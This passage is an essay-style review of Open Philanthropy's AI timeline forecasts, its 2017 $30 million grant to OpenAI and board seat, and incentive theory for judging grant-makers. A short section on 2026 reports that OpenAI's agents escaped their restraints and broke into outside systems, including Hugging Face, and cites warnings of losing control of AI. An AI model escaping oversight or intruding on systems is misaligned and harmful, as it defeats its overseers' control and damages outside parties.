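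In a reply to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a LessWrong commenter who had worked at a research centre funded by Open Philanthropy agreed with part of this. He wrote that if one had to ascribe beliefs to the whole organisation around 2020, they would be a median AI timeline of about 30 years and about a 10% chance of ruin. Most of the argument was about what followed from those beliefs, and participants were judging three different things: the forecast, the reasoning behind it, and the grants.

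### Scoring the forecast

The blogger titotal objected that nobody can yet call the forecasts bad, because neither event has happened. Matthew Barnett, another commenter, pointed out that Cotra defined transformative AI strictly. It had to change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which she took to mean making the world economy grow by 20–30% a year if people used it wherever it was profitable. Barnett's own median forecast for AI that met this definition was still about 2045.

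Holden Karnofsky, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's AI work from 2016 to 2022, estimated in November 2021 that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, a 50% chance by 2060 and a two-in-three chance by 2100. By the end of 2025 he thought it more likely than not to arrive by about 2031. He accepted that his earlier estimates might count as bad, depending on how foreseeable the change was.

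New evidence should change people's minds, so a revised forecast doesn't prove that the earlier one was a mistake. But a well-calibrated forecaster's revisions shouldn't keep going in the same direction. Cotra also shortened her timeline substantially two years after her report. Two large revisions in the same direction, by colleagues who had seen the same evidence, are a mild sign that both of their original forecasts were too late. If the next few revisions also shorten the timelines, the sign will be stronger.

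Yudkowsky's charge against "Oxford" effective altruists held up less well. Toby Ord replied with the results of a 2017 exercise in which he and seven colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute each drew a curve of when they expected artificial general intelligence. Their median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle of these is 2034, only 17 years away at the time. This answers the charge about timelines for that group, though Ord's published estimate of the risk from AI was 10%, which Yudkowsky would still consider far too low.

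How Open Philanthropy's forecasting looks also depends on whom it is compared with. One commenter cited a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters, people with outstanding records on other questions, expected the most expensive AI training run to cost $35 million in 2024 and $100 million in 2030. Cotra's report had predicted a $1 billion run by 2025. Yudkowsky suggested that forecasters hired by a funder might have told it what it wanted to hear, but then they should have been much more bullish. He conceded that honest error on their part was somewhat more likely than he had thought.

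Another commenter tried to score Yudkowsky by the same standard. In 2017 Yudkowsky made an even-odds bet that AI would kill everyone by January 2030, and in December 2022 he implied in a post that a child conceived then might not live to see kindergarten. The commenter inferred a median between 2028 and 2030 from these statements. He thought Yudkowsky would be closer than Cotra if AI able to replace humanity arrived before 2037, and gave that a 55% chance. Yudkowsky replied that he had mainly said nobody knew, and that saying "I don't know" is better than saying a lot of wrong things.

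He is right that admitting ignorance can be better than false precision. But a person who only admits ignorance can't later claim to have been more accurate than someone who gave a number. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found the same obstacle when he looked for old predictions to score, because many were too imprecise to judge. The obvious substitute is to read a person's old writings for signs of what they believed. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* does this and reports coming away with a lower opinion of Yudkowsky's record than before. This method is open to the selection problem described earlier, because a reader who has formed an impression will notice the passages that fit it.

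Even a clear result gives limited evidence about who forecasts better. Suppose one forecaster gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and another gave 60%. If it arrives by then, the odds that the second is the better forecaster rise by a factor of 6. If it doesn't, the odds that the first is better rise by a factor of 2.25. A factor of 6 is substantial but not overwhelming, and asking ten more questions about AI timelines wouldn't make up the difference, because all of them would depend on the same event.

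### Scoring the reasoning

Whether a forecast comes true doesn't settle whether its reasoning was good, and Yudkowsky cared more about the reasoning. Cotra had estimated how much computing it would take to train a transformative model by comparing it with several biological quantities. These ranged from the computation a human brain performs while growing up, for which her central estimate was about 10²⁸ operations, to that of all animal brains over evolution, for which it was about 10⁴¹. She then assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three and a half years, and asked when somebody could afford the computing still needed.

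Yudkowsky thought the comparisons were absurd, since engineers don't build things the way nature does. The former research-centre employee thought the method was bad but better than the alternatives. He argued that it had roughly worked when people compared natural and artificial designs in other fields, though he admitted that little written evidence supported this. A third commenter asked how much such an argument should change anyone's mind. If the best available argument is crazy, the commenter suggested, it may only be the clearest of many unlikely stories, and a sensible person would barely change her opinion.

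Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* forecast, replaced the numbers in Cotra's spreadsheet with ones he found more plausible and got a median of about 2030. His supporters think this shows that the framework was useful and only the inputs were wrong. Yudkowsky argued that if the same method gives 2030 or 2050 depending on who fills it in, people are choosing the numbers to match their intuitions. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions, although he agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe.

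Both can be right. A model that leaves the answer this open is useful for finding out where two people disagree, but it doesn't give a funder good reason to adopt any particular date. By that standard, Open Philanthropy was not at fault for publishing the report, though it may have been for relying on the result.

Carlsmith reached his 5% estimate by multiplying the probabilities of several steps that would all have to happen. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy, because someone who is slightly too doubtful at every step ends up far too doubtful overall. Six steps at 60% each give a 5% chance, but six steps at 80% give 26%. The multiplication is correct, so the objection succeeds only if the probabilities given to individual steps were too low. A reviewer can check this by asking whether the forecaster would have given similar odds to steps that have since happened.

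Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had disagreed with parts of both reports, saw them as honest attempts to work things out in public, where others could criticise them. Yudkowsky accepted that the authors were earnest, but said "There are higher things to aspire to in life besides earnest error." He thought they had failed at the harder task of keeping their beliefs from drifting towards what suited their funders and friends.

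Earnestness makes the next report less likely to be dishonest, but it has little bearing on whether the report will be accurate. A funder choosing whose forecasts to rely on needs to know about accuracy.

### Scoring the grants

Karnofsky's main defence was that a person can make good decisions despite being bad at prediction. He compared himself with a trader who works hard on whether to buy a stock and how to limit the losses, but doesn't try to estimate the full range of its future prices. He had thought a 10–50% chance of transformative AI by 2036 was plenty of reason to act urgently. He said he had spent considerable time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if it had only ten, five or three years, and making sure it was doing those things.

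This defence depends on how much more valuable the urgent projects were. Suppose a funder must choose between a fast project that helps only if AI arrives before 2036 and a slow one that is worth 3 units if AI arrives later and nothing otherwise.

| Chance of AI before 2036 | Fast project, if worth 10 units when AI comes early | Fast project, if worth 30 units when AI comes early | Slow project |
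|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 15.0 | 1.5 |

If the fast project is worth 10 units, a funder who says 10% when she should say 50% will choose the wrong project. If it is worth 30, perhaps because hardly anyone else is preparing for early AI, she will choose it with either forecast. Several people in the discussion believed Open Philanthropy was in the second position. One wrote that most of its AI safety money had gone to work aimed at shorter timelines and higher risk than its supposed official view. He cited a 2016 statement in which Karnofsky said a greater than 10% chance of advanced AI within 20 years was an important reason for giving the cause so much priority.

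But the forecast can still affect how much a funder spends. In the last example, raising it from 10% to 50% makes the fast project five times as valuable. A funder who believed the higher figure would have lowered her standards for such projects, hired more people to find them, and saved less for later. This is roughly what people with short timelines were asking for. Karnofsky thought it would have made things worse, because many of them wanted to put less effort into policy and to spend money quickly whether or not there were good projects to fund. His view is plausible, since money has diminishing returns in a small field, but it relies on his own judgement of the available projects, and he is the person who turned them down.

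Yudkowsky argued that when a funder tells applicants that AI is probably far off and probably won't kill everyone, it attracts researchers who are comfortable with that view and teaches the rest to sound as if they were. He thought the resulting papers did more harm than good. The former research-centre employee, however, remembered Open Philanthropy staff refusing to tell him what they believed about a question, so that grantees wouldn't adapt to it. He had found this frustrating. His memory is evidence of good intentions, but it can't show how unsuccessful applicants had described their work or who had decided not to apply.

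Two months after ChatGPT's release, Open Philanthropy published a report by Tom Davidson that implied much shorter timelines than Cotra's. An engineer who had worked on the report commented that the basic model existed by December 2021, and that Davidson spent the following year adding features, collecting criticism and checking the results. That is a normal schedule for such a report, so the timing doesn't show that Open Philanthropy suppressed the forecast until such views were respectable. But another commenter recalled a private talk in 2018 at which people close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality, for fear of attracting others to AI who would ignore the danger. If so, scoring the organisation's published views may not measure the beliefs it acted on.

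Most of this testimony comes from people with a stake in the answer, recalling events years later. Open Philanthropy's grant records could provide better evidence. Someone could take every AI proposal it considered between 2016 and 2022, including those it rejected, and hide the names and decisions. A group of judges with short timelines and a group with long timelines could then say which proposals they would have funded, given what people knew at the time. If the two groups mostly chose the same grants, the forecasts made little difference to where the money went. If the short-timeline judges would have funded many of the rejected proposals, Yudkowsky would have a strong case that the forecasts shaped the funding, though this wouldn't show whether those projects would have helped.

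## The 2017 grant to OpenAI, worked through

Outsiders can't see most of the files that would show how well Open Philanthropy chose its early AI grants. The $30 million grant to OpenAI, its largest AI grant up to that point, is a partial exception because Open Philanthropy published its reasons at the time. Readers can now compare those reasons with more than nine years of results.

### The record of March 2017

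Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended giving OpenAI $10 million a year for three years, to spend as it liked. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other board member. Open Philanthropy thought the money would probably do some good by itself, but it based its case for the grant on the partnership, which it expected to produce most of the benefit.

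Open Philanthropy wanted close ties with organisations outside universities and government that were trying to build transformative AI, were advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. It thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. If transformative AI arrived within 20 years, it thought OpenAI was fairly likely to be extraordinarily important, with far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It also found it very hard to plan ten years ahead, so rather than back a particular line of research, it preferred to have a place inside a leading laboratory, where it could respond to whatever happened.

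Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to argue for alignment research, for serious study of future policy problems and for high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy would review the grant informally each year, and more thoroughly after three years, when it would consider renewing it. It set out three questions for these reviews:

- Had the partnership changed what OpenAI did, or what Open Philanthropy thought?
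- Was OpenAI still one of the few leading AI research groups?
- How far did Open Philanthropy and OpenAI's leaders agree about the risks from advanced AI?

It also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Those ties affected the decision as well as how it looked, because Open Philanthropy relied largely on its technical advisers to decide which organisations qualified, and two of those advisers worked for OpenAI. Their advice on that question was good, since OpenAI did become as important as Open Philanthropy had guessed. But the same friendships may also have shaped Open Philanthropy's belief that OpenAI's leaders largely shared its values, which was harder to check and has held up less well. Disclosing a conflict of interest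 lets readers discount the advice, but it doesn't give the funder a second opinion. Although Open Philanthropy talked to other AI laboratories and to safety organisations before deciding, it didn't publish what they thought of the grant.

### What Open Philanthropy left out

Open Philanthropy published no probabilities. It described itself as willing to invest a lot for "a relatively small chance of very large impact", which could mean a 1% chance or a 20% chance. It didn't name any alternative use of the $30 million that it had rejected, or estimate the value of a day a week of its executive director's time.

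Open Philanthropy also didn't publish a worst case for the grant. It acknowledged that OpenAI's early plan to distribute AI widely might reduce the risks or increase them, and it expected that the two organisations might disagree in future. But it didn't discuss what would happen if it disagreed with OpenAI and lost, or if its support helped OpenAI do something it thought dangerous.

The strangest gap is that Open Philanthropy didn't say how long Karnofsky would hold the board seat or who would choose his successor, even though the case for the grant depended on the partnership.

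Some of this has an innocent explanation. OpenAI's staff reviewed the text before publication, and it would be hard for a funder to publish a list of ways its new partner might endanger the world. Open Philanthropy also said that explaining its full thinking about the size of the grant would be prohibitively difficult. An internal memo may contain everything missing from the public version.

The follow-up questions have a different weakness, because nobody specified which answers would count as failure. The second question can't distinguish a good grant from a bad one, because if OpenAI became a leader, Karnofsky's influence would matter more, but so would any help Open Philanthropy had given to a reckless company.

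### What happened next

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company controlled by its non-profit board. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, told the journalist Kelsey Piper that OpenAI had raised as much as it could as a pure non-profit. Sam Altman, who had been co-chair of the board when Open Philanthropy made the grant, became chief executive at about the same time. So the people who later ran the company were not quite the leaders Open Philanthropy had assessed in 2017.

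Karnofsky stayed on the board after the three years and left in 2021. He cited a potential conflict of interest, as his wife, Daniela Amodei, had by then left OpenAI and helped start Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. Some observers have guessed that Karnofsky recommended her. Others believe that no formal "Open Philanthropy seat" existed after he left.

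In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to alignment research over the next four years. One defender of the grant took this promise as a sign that the grant had paid off. A sceptic pointed out that the computing power used in training had been growing by a factor of about 4.2 a year. At that rate, a fifth of the 2023 total would be less than 0.1% of the 2027 total. In May 2024 OpenAI dissolved the team that was supposed to use the promised computing power.

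On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. It gave few details, even to OpenAI's staff, most of whom threatened to leave. The next day, one user of the Effective Altruism Forum still thought the 2017 grant looked like a good bet, but worried that Altman would either start a less careful lab or return and remove the directors who cared about safety. Altman returned within a week. Toner and another director, Tasha McCauley, then lost their seats, according to Gizmodo's *The Old OpenAI Board*. Toner said the dismissal was about the board's ability to supervise the company.

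The law firm WilmerHale later investigated the dismissal for OpenAI. It found that the old board had been entitled to dismiss Altman but that his conduct hadn't required it, and that the directors had acted hastily, without making a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond. In March 2024 Altman rejoined the board along with three new directors, whose experience was mostly in running companies and large charities.

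In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have taken control away from the non-profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware objected, and the version that took effect in October 2025 kept the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control. The foundation appoints and dismisses the company's directors, and its Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model. It also received a 26% stake in the company, then worth about $130 billion. But it gave up its exclusive claim to govern artificial general intelligence if OpenAI builds it, and Microsoft may sell products based on OpenAI's technology until 2032. A lawyer who had fought the original plan thought the result was much better than that plan but much worse than what OpenAI had promised in its early years.

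By September 2026, OpenAI's safety procedures were under renewed scrutiny. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) reports that the company's agents had escaped their restraints and broken into outside computer systems without its researchers' knowledge. The July intrusion at Hugging Face was one of these incidents.

The new director was Christiano. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would join its board and safety committee, and would attend the company's board meetings without a vote. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warned of a meaningful risk that people would catastrophically and permanently lose control of AI in the very near term. He didn't think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce it significantly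 if it rose to the occasion. Open Philanthropy made much the same bet in 2017, but it also gave OpenAI $30 million.

### Did the money speed OpenAI up?

Dustin Moskovitz, who with Cari Tuna provides most of Open Philanthropy's money, has given the fullest account of what would have happened without the grant. He went back to messages from 2016 and discussed the question with Karnofsky. He thinks it is effectively certain that OpenAI would have started anyway. Most likely, he thinks, it would have run short of money sooner, and so raised more and created its for-profit company before 2019, or its other backers would have promised more at the beginning.

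If he is right, the grant may have delayed the race a little by letting OpenAI remain a pure non-profit for longer. Moskovitz hopes it did, and is sceptical that it made AI arrive sooner. But he paid for the grant and Karnofsky recommended it, so neither is impartial.

An anonymous forum user replied that critics usually imagine OpenAI having less money or having to accept worse terms from another funder, rather than not existing at all. The user also asked why OpenAI would give away a board seat if it could raise the money on better terms. Moskovitz answered that young organisations normally offer seats to their major backers, and that Altman had been inviting Open Philanthropy to join in and showed no sign of needing to close a deal.

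The grant was 3% of the roughly $1 billion that OpenAI's founders and backers had pledged, but a much larger share of its annual spending. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its total, which implies that it spent around $32 million that year. The grant's $10 million a year is nearly a third of that. The comparison with pledges is better if OpenAI could draw on them whenever it needed to. Otherwise, the comparison with spending is better.

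Another forum user compared AI research to drawing balls from an urn. Each draw costs $1 million and has, say, a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough impressive enough to attract serious investors. Thirty draws then have a 26% chance of producing at least one. If OpenAI could already afford 100 draws, thirty more would raise its chance of a breakthrough by about 10 percentage points. If it could already afford 1,000, they would raise it by about 0.001 percentage points. The user accepted that the effect must be small if OpenAI had access to much more money.

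Moskovitz thought the comparison was bad in any case. He had sat on the board of Vicarious, another AI laboratory, which raised several rounds of money on a good story and modest progress. OpenAI only needed to raise another $30 million when its money ran out, which takes far less than a breakthrough. His experience is relevant, but Vicarious is only one company. The urn also leaves out the possibility he considers most likely, in which OpenAI raises a larger sum earlier and moves faster. I expect the money had a small effect on the pace of AI, but nobody has established whether it sped AI up or slowed it down.

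### The price of an endorsement

Hoffman (2017) objected to the grant within weeks, in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. Some people had called the board seat cheap at 3% of OpenAI's pledged funding. Hoffman argued that the low price was the problem, because if $30 million meant little to OpenAI, it must have been getting something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's public support. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

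In the comments he presented this as a dilemma. Either the grant was large enough to expand OpenAI, in which case Open Philanthropy was helping an organisation he thought would increase the risk from AI, or it was small and the benefit to OpenAI was Open Philanthropy's approval.

A reader who disclosed a friendship with someone connected to both organisations suggested other explanations. OpenAI might have valued Karnofsky's advice, and charged for the seat so that it could refuse everyone else who wanted one. The same reader doubted that OpenAI needed approval, since it had famous founders and could hire anyone it wanted. Another reader couldn't think of anyone who had taken the grant as proof that OpenAI was serious about safety. Hoffman replied that he was worried about the following year, when people deciding where to work or give would see OpenAI listed among Open Philanthropy's AI safety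 grants. If the other safety organisations Open Philanthropy funded kept quiet about OpenAI's faults, he said, newcomers would assume that everyone agreed.

Even if Altman wanted only good advice, the grant could still have sent him recruits and softened his critics. Several people who looked back in 2023 and 2024 thought it had done both. They remembered a period when many effective altruists privately thought OpenAI was dangerous, said little in public and went to work there. These are critics' memories, and nobody has measured how many of those people would have joined without the grant. Some of the recruits did safety research, which is part of what Open Philanthropy wanted.

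Still, Hoffman identified a downside that Open Philanthropy hadn't mentioned, before anyone knew how OpenAI would turn out. Christiano tried to avoid the same downside in 2026 by writing that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. Open Philanthropy had instead told its readers that OpenAI's leaders shared its values.

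### Fowler's argument

The LessWrong dispute of 2024 began with a short post. Fowler, in *Stephen Fowler's Shortform*, who said he had no inside knowledge of Open Philanthropy, argued from three premises:

1. OpenAI was clearly failing to put safety ahead of making its models more capable.
2. This was the default outcome, because people and companies rarely turn down huge profits and power.
3. Decision-makers who face no consequences for terrible decisions have nothing at stake.

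He concluded that everyone involved in recommending the grant should lose their say in AI safety decisions. The first two premises concern only whether the grant was a bad bet, which is a separate question from whether that penalty makes sense.

Few people in the discussion disputed the first premise. Several objected to the second because OpenAI was a non-profit in 2017. Fowler answered that the temptation of power remained, and that people should be suspicious of promises that nobody can enforce and that will become very lucrative to break. OpenAI's restructuring two years later supports him, and a careful funder in 2017 could have given it a substantial probability.

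But the second premise doesn't show that the grant was bad. If OpenAI was likely to become reckless by default, a director who could prevent that was worth more, although he was also less likely to succeed. Suppose Karnofsky's presence would reduce OpenAI's chance of going wrong from 80% to 78%. He would probably fail, but the seat might still be worth $30 million. One commenter who accepted all three premises rejected the conclusion for roughly this reason. He thought the grant had probably done more harm than good but had looked great beforehand.

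The discussion changed most when a user called Buck pointed out that Open Philanthropy had never based its case on making OpenAI faster. Fowler agreed but had other objections. He said the grant had achieved little influence, as the board's failure to remove Altman showed. It had helped OpenAI present itself as safe and encouraged people to work there. It had also given money directly to an organisation trying to build artificial general intelligence. He suggested that $30 million could instead have paid for an organisation the size of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for about a decade, or saved around 1,300 children's lives.

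Buck's reply is correct but leaves out that Open Philanthropy also expected general support for OpenAI to be beneficial by itself, as another reader noticed. Speed wasn't the purpose of the grant, but Open Philanthropy apparently counted OpenAI's growth as a small benefit when it might have been harmful.

Buck also objected to using the failed dismissal as evidence. When the board fired Altman, traders on prediction markets thought there was a real chance he would stay out. If he had, Fowler would presumably not have called the grant's influence underwhelming, so Fowler was judging the bet partly by how one week went. Fowler moved slightly towards this view, but thought that Open Philanthropy had known much more about OpenAI than those traders did.

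The markets are little help in judging the 2017 grant, because nobody could have estimated the odds of that fight six years in advance. They do show that the influence was real enough to be tested. It's less clear that winning the fight would have made anyone safer. If most of the staff had followed Altman to another company, the directors would have kept control of an organisation with few employees.

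Other participants thought buying the board seat was sound and the mistake was losing it. One was surprised that nobody had fought harder to keep the seat, which he considered among the most important assets AI safety had. Wei Dai was harsher, writing that if the aim was to buy influence inside OpenAI, the people who got it had used it terribly and had misled others about how public-spirited OpenAI would be. He cited a 2022 exchange in which someone brought up OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements, which stop former employees from criticising the company. Karnofsky, who had left the board by then but could still have asked about the agreements, answered that he hadn't signed one and didn't know whether OpenAI used them.

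### Three illustrative estimates

These arguments can go into one calculation, with illustrative inputs. As in the invented grant for safety staff, one unit is a cut of 0.01 percentage points in the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose that useful influence over OpenAI would be worth 20 units, and that each week sooner that AI arrives subtracts 0.5 units because people have less time to prepare. The alternative in the earlier example produced 0.01 units per $1 million, so $30 million would have produced 0.3 units there.

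One forum user's rough guess is a starting point for estimating the effect of the endorsement. He thought the grant was probably Open Philanthropy's best, but he estimated that effective altruists working at OpenAI had brought advanced AI between six months and three years closer. He said most people he talked to believed the effect was smaller, and that the grant wasn't the reason most of these effective altruists worked there. If the grant was responsible for 5% of the effect, it brought advanced AI between one and eight weeks closer.

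| | Favourable | Middle | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of useful influence | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Expected gain from influence | +5.0 | +2.0 | +1.0 |
| Speed-up from the money | None | None | 1 week (−0.5) |
| Speed-up from the endorsement | 1 week (−0.5) | 2 weeks (−1.0) | 8 weeks (−4.0) |
| Opportunity cost | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| **Total** | **+4.2** | **+0.7** | **−3.8** |

Changing one input of the middle set at a time shows which ones matter.

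| Change to the middle set | Total |
|---|---|
| The chance of influence is 25% | +3.7 |
| The chance of influence is 5% | −0.3 |
| The money brings AI one week closer | +0.2 |
| The money delays AI by one week | +1.2 |
| The endorsement brings AI eight weeks closer | −2.3 |
| The alternative is twice as valuable | +0.4 |

Whether the grant was good or bad depends most on the endorsement. In the middle set, the grant breaks even if the endorsement brings AI 3.4 weeks closer, well inside the range of one to eight weeks. The chance of influence matters second most, and the grant breaks even if that chance is 6.5%. The $30 million gets most of the attention but matters much less, because the alternative would have to be more than three times as good as assumed to change the answer.

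People who accept the same facts may still disagree about how to weigh speed against safety. In 2023 the forum user who admired the grant asked a critic to suppose that it had made the race 0.001% faster and OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment. The user thought that would be an amazingly good trade, though he expected the true speed-up to be much larger. The critic's instinct was that a 0.1% speed-up would outweigh the extra focus, but he was so unsure that a decent argument could have changed his mind. In the middle set, the grant breaks even if each lost week does 0.85 units of harm instead of 0.5, and nobody can estimate that number to within a factor of two.

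The estimate of what effective altruists did at OpenAI also dates from 2023, after ChatGPT's release. A reviewer who used it to judge the decision would be assuming the funder had information she didn't have. In 2017 a reasonable person might have estimated the effect of the endorsement at a week or less, because OpenAI was one of several laboratories and had no important product. If the effect is set at half a week, the middle total is +1.45.

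### The decision, the seat and the outcome

The 2017 decision looks like a defensible bet that Open Philanthropy prepared badly. Open Philanthropy recognised how important OpenAI might become when few other philanthropists were paying attention, and a chance to influence such an organisation, if it was real, was worth much more than $30 million. So the grant doesn't seem to have been obviously bad beforehand. But Open Philanthropy relied on advisers who worked for OpenAI, and it seems to have overlooked the harm its endorsement could do. Hoffman's post came too late to affect the original decision, but if Open Philanthropy paid in yearly instalments, it had read or could have read his objection before it sent the second and third.

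The internal memo from before March 2017 could change this verdict in either direction. It would show what chance of success Open Philanthropy had in mind, whether it had considered a worst case, and how else it might have spent the money. Notes from its conversations with other laboratories and safety organisations would show whether anyone without ties to OpenAI had warned against the grant, and whether anyone had answered the warning.

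The handling of the board seat is easier to criticise. Karnofsky was about to marry into the family of an OpenAI researcher, so a falling-out between that researcher and OpenAI would put him in a difficult position. Open Philanthropy could have foreseen that he might need a successor, even without foreseeing Anthropic. Since the partnership was the main reason for the grant, Open Philanthropy should have asked for an agreement about who would choose his successor.

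OpenAI might have refused a written agreement, and even a signed one would have had limits. Directors owe their loyalty to the organisation they direct, so Open Philanthropy could not have controlled a director's vote. Toner's arrival also kept someone with similar concerns on the board for two more years. The directors were responsible for their mistakes in November 2023, such as failing to explain the dismissal to the staff. It would be unfair to blame Open Philanthropy, whose own representative had left the board in 2021.

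A reviewer would need the terms of the grant, the board's minutes from 2017 to 2021 and any correspondence about Karnofsky's successor to judge this. The minutes would also show whether he changed any decisions. Moskovitz says that Karnofsky made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on them, but admits that a director's influence is hard to establish. Another forum user remembered Ajeya Cotra saying that the seat had led to good changes she couldn't describe for legal reasons, but this account is second-hand and outsiders can't check it.

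The partnership didn't give Open Philanthropy lasting influence. By the end of 2023 neither Karnofsky nor Toner was on the board, and the incidents of 2026 are not what anyone hoped the grant would lead to. It is much less certain that the grant left the world worse off. OpenAI might have behaved worse without Karnofsky, or grown more slowly without the endorsement. The non-profit still controls the company, but the attorneys general deserve more of the credit for that than a grant made eight years earlier. Christiano's appointment gives the original idea another chance, although he had led alignment research at OpenAI and might have been invited even without the grant.

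OpenAI's accounts from 2017 to 2019, and the terms of its backers' pledges, could show whether the grant increased its spending. Researchers could survey people who joined in those years about whether Open Philanthropy's support influenced them, though what OpenAI has since become would colour their memories. The thorough review that Open Philanthropy planned for the end of the three years would be better evidence. It doesn't appear to have published one, and may never have written one, because it tied the review to renewal. If a review from 2020 exists, it would be worth more than any written now, because the people who wrote it had watched Karnofsky at work for three years and were writing before ChatGPT was released.

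## Rewards and penalties for those who bet

Suppose a reviewer were able to read Open Philanthropy's internal memo and confirmed that the OpenAI grant was a defensible but badly prepared bet. Someone would still have to decide what should happen to the people who made it. That decision would also affect future bets, because every grant-maker who heard about it would learn what happens to people whose bets fail.

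### The exchange of 2024

Fowler wanted everyone involved in recommending the grant to lose their say over AI safety. A commenter on his post went further, writing that everyone who had encouraged people to work with companies building more capable AI should retire or be forced out. The commenter saw no need to blame them, since they had their reasons, but thought that leaders who had chosen wrongly should not keep leading.

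A second user asked whether anyone whose decision turns out badly should lose their post, and whether such a rule would strongly discourage positive expected-value bets that are likely to fail. The user later explained that a good leader who expects to lose her post if a bet fails has to count her departure as a loss to the world, and may then be right to refuse the bet. Even if no leader reasons this way, the rule gradually removes those who make such bets.

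The invented grant for safety staff shows how strong this effect can be. It is worth +0.20 units against +0.10 for the alternative, but has an 85% chance of achieving nothing or doing harm. Suppose the funder would lose her post after any such failure, but never for choosing the alternative. If her successor would do 0.12 units less good than she would, the expected loss is 0.85 × 0.12, or about 0.10 units, which cancels the grant's advantage. If she would lose her post only when the grant does harm (a 10% chance), she should refuse the grant only if her successor would do more than a full unit less good.

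A user called Ben replied that the first comment was not about bad results in general. As he understood it, trying to nudge companies a little by helping them was an obviously doomed strategy when those companies stood to make billions by risking human extinction. The leaders had therefore decided badly at the time and should lose respect and power. He denied that this would discourage good bets, because it only meant revising opinions of people based on the quality of their past decisions. The second user accepted that the first comment was narrower than it had seemed.

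Joe Collman answered that this kind of updating can discourage good bets too. A fair judge would also count the losses from projects that a funder turned down, but these are hard to see and are largest for projects that nobody else would have supported. Someone who wants to look like a good decision-maker should therefore make safe bets with a modest positive value and rely on nobody noticing her missed opportunities. Collman thought judges would need some way to give people more influence as well as take it away. His impression was that Open Philanthropy had been making too few unclear bets in recent years, and that it especially did not need more pressure towards caution.

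Ben and Collman could both be right, since Ben was describing what the evidence supports and Collman what people will do once they know that others are watching. But Ben's argument holds only if it was obvious beforehand that the strategy would fail, which is less clear for the OpenAI grant.

Another participant doubted that penalties would influence anybody, because the people making these decisions already believed that AI might kill them, and few people choosing a grant imagine that a scattered field will unite seven years later to exclude them. Someone replied that people worry about their future reputation in their industry all the time. If the doubter is right, penalties won't make anyone more careful or more timid, and will only change who makes the next decision.

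### Paying for effort that nobody can see

Economists have a theory for part of this problem. A foundation can't watch its grant-maker all day, so it doesn't know whether she called the company's former employees. In 1979 the economist Bengt Holmström showed that her pay should depend on anything that carries extra information about her effort, and on nothing else, a result called the informativeness principle. If her pay also depends on luck, she bears a risk that gives her no reason to work harder, and the foundation has to pay her more to accept it.

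In the simplest case, she is either careful or careless. If the value she gets from money grows with its logarithm, the best contract is

pay = *B* + *K* × (1 − *L*)

where *L* is the likelihood ratio for the observed result, careless over careful. *B* and *K* are amounts that the foundation sets so that she will take the job and find care worthwhile. The example below sets *K* at $10,000.

| Result of the grant | Probability if careful | Probability if careless | Change in pay |
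|---|---|---|---|
| A hit | 10% | 2% | +$8,000 |
| No effect | 88% | 78% | +$1,100 |
| Serious harm | 2% | 20% | −$90,000 |

A grant that achieves nothing earns her a small bonus, because a careless person would more often have done harm. A foundation that dismisses people for every failed grant treats a grant that achieves nothing (second row) like one that does harm (third row), although only the harmful one suggests carelessness and the other suggests care.

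The contract in the table is for a foundation that sees only results. If the foundation has a complete file on how she investigated the grant, her pay shouldn't depend on the result. The principle also supports comparing her with other grant-makers. If a change of government ruined every funder's policy grants in the same year, the foundation can't learn how hard she worked from the failure of hers.

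### Why reputation makes people cautious

Holmström also studied managers who receive no bonus but work to build a reputation. Employers infer a manager's ability from her results and offer her better or worse jobs. The employers are only updating, as Ben had put it, and don't mean to punish her.

If employers update correctly, a risky bet can't lower a person's expected reputation. The funder of long shots, for example, is equally likely to be a good picker or a poor one. Her next grant has a 94% chance of failing, and a failure would lower the estimated chance that she is good to 48%. A hit, which has a 6% chance, would raise it to 83%. The average, weighted by these probabilities, is still 50%. Her risk depends on how employers act on the estimate. If they dismiss anyone whose estimate falls below 50%, a single long shot gives her a 94% chance of losing her job. If they wait until it falls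 below 20%, she can fail 16 times in a row and keep her job.

Good funders therefore needn't fear updating, as long as people act only on large changes. But it doesn't remove Collman's problem, because a funder who refuses every unusual proposal keeps her reputation unchanged.

Concern for reputation can also push people to copy others, as David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein showed in a 1990 model of investment. In the model, able managers often agree because they tend to notice the same true signs, while poor managers make scattered mistakes. A manager who fails alone therefore looks less able than one who fails along with everyone else, which can be put down to bad luck. As a result, she may copy the others even when her own information gives her reason to think they are wrong. A grant-maker with the same incentive may support a research group that three other foundations already fund, even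 though her money would do more good elsewhere.

### Tolerating early failure

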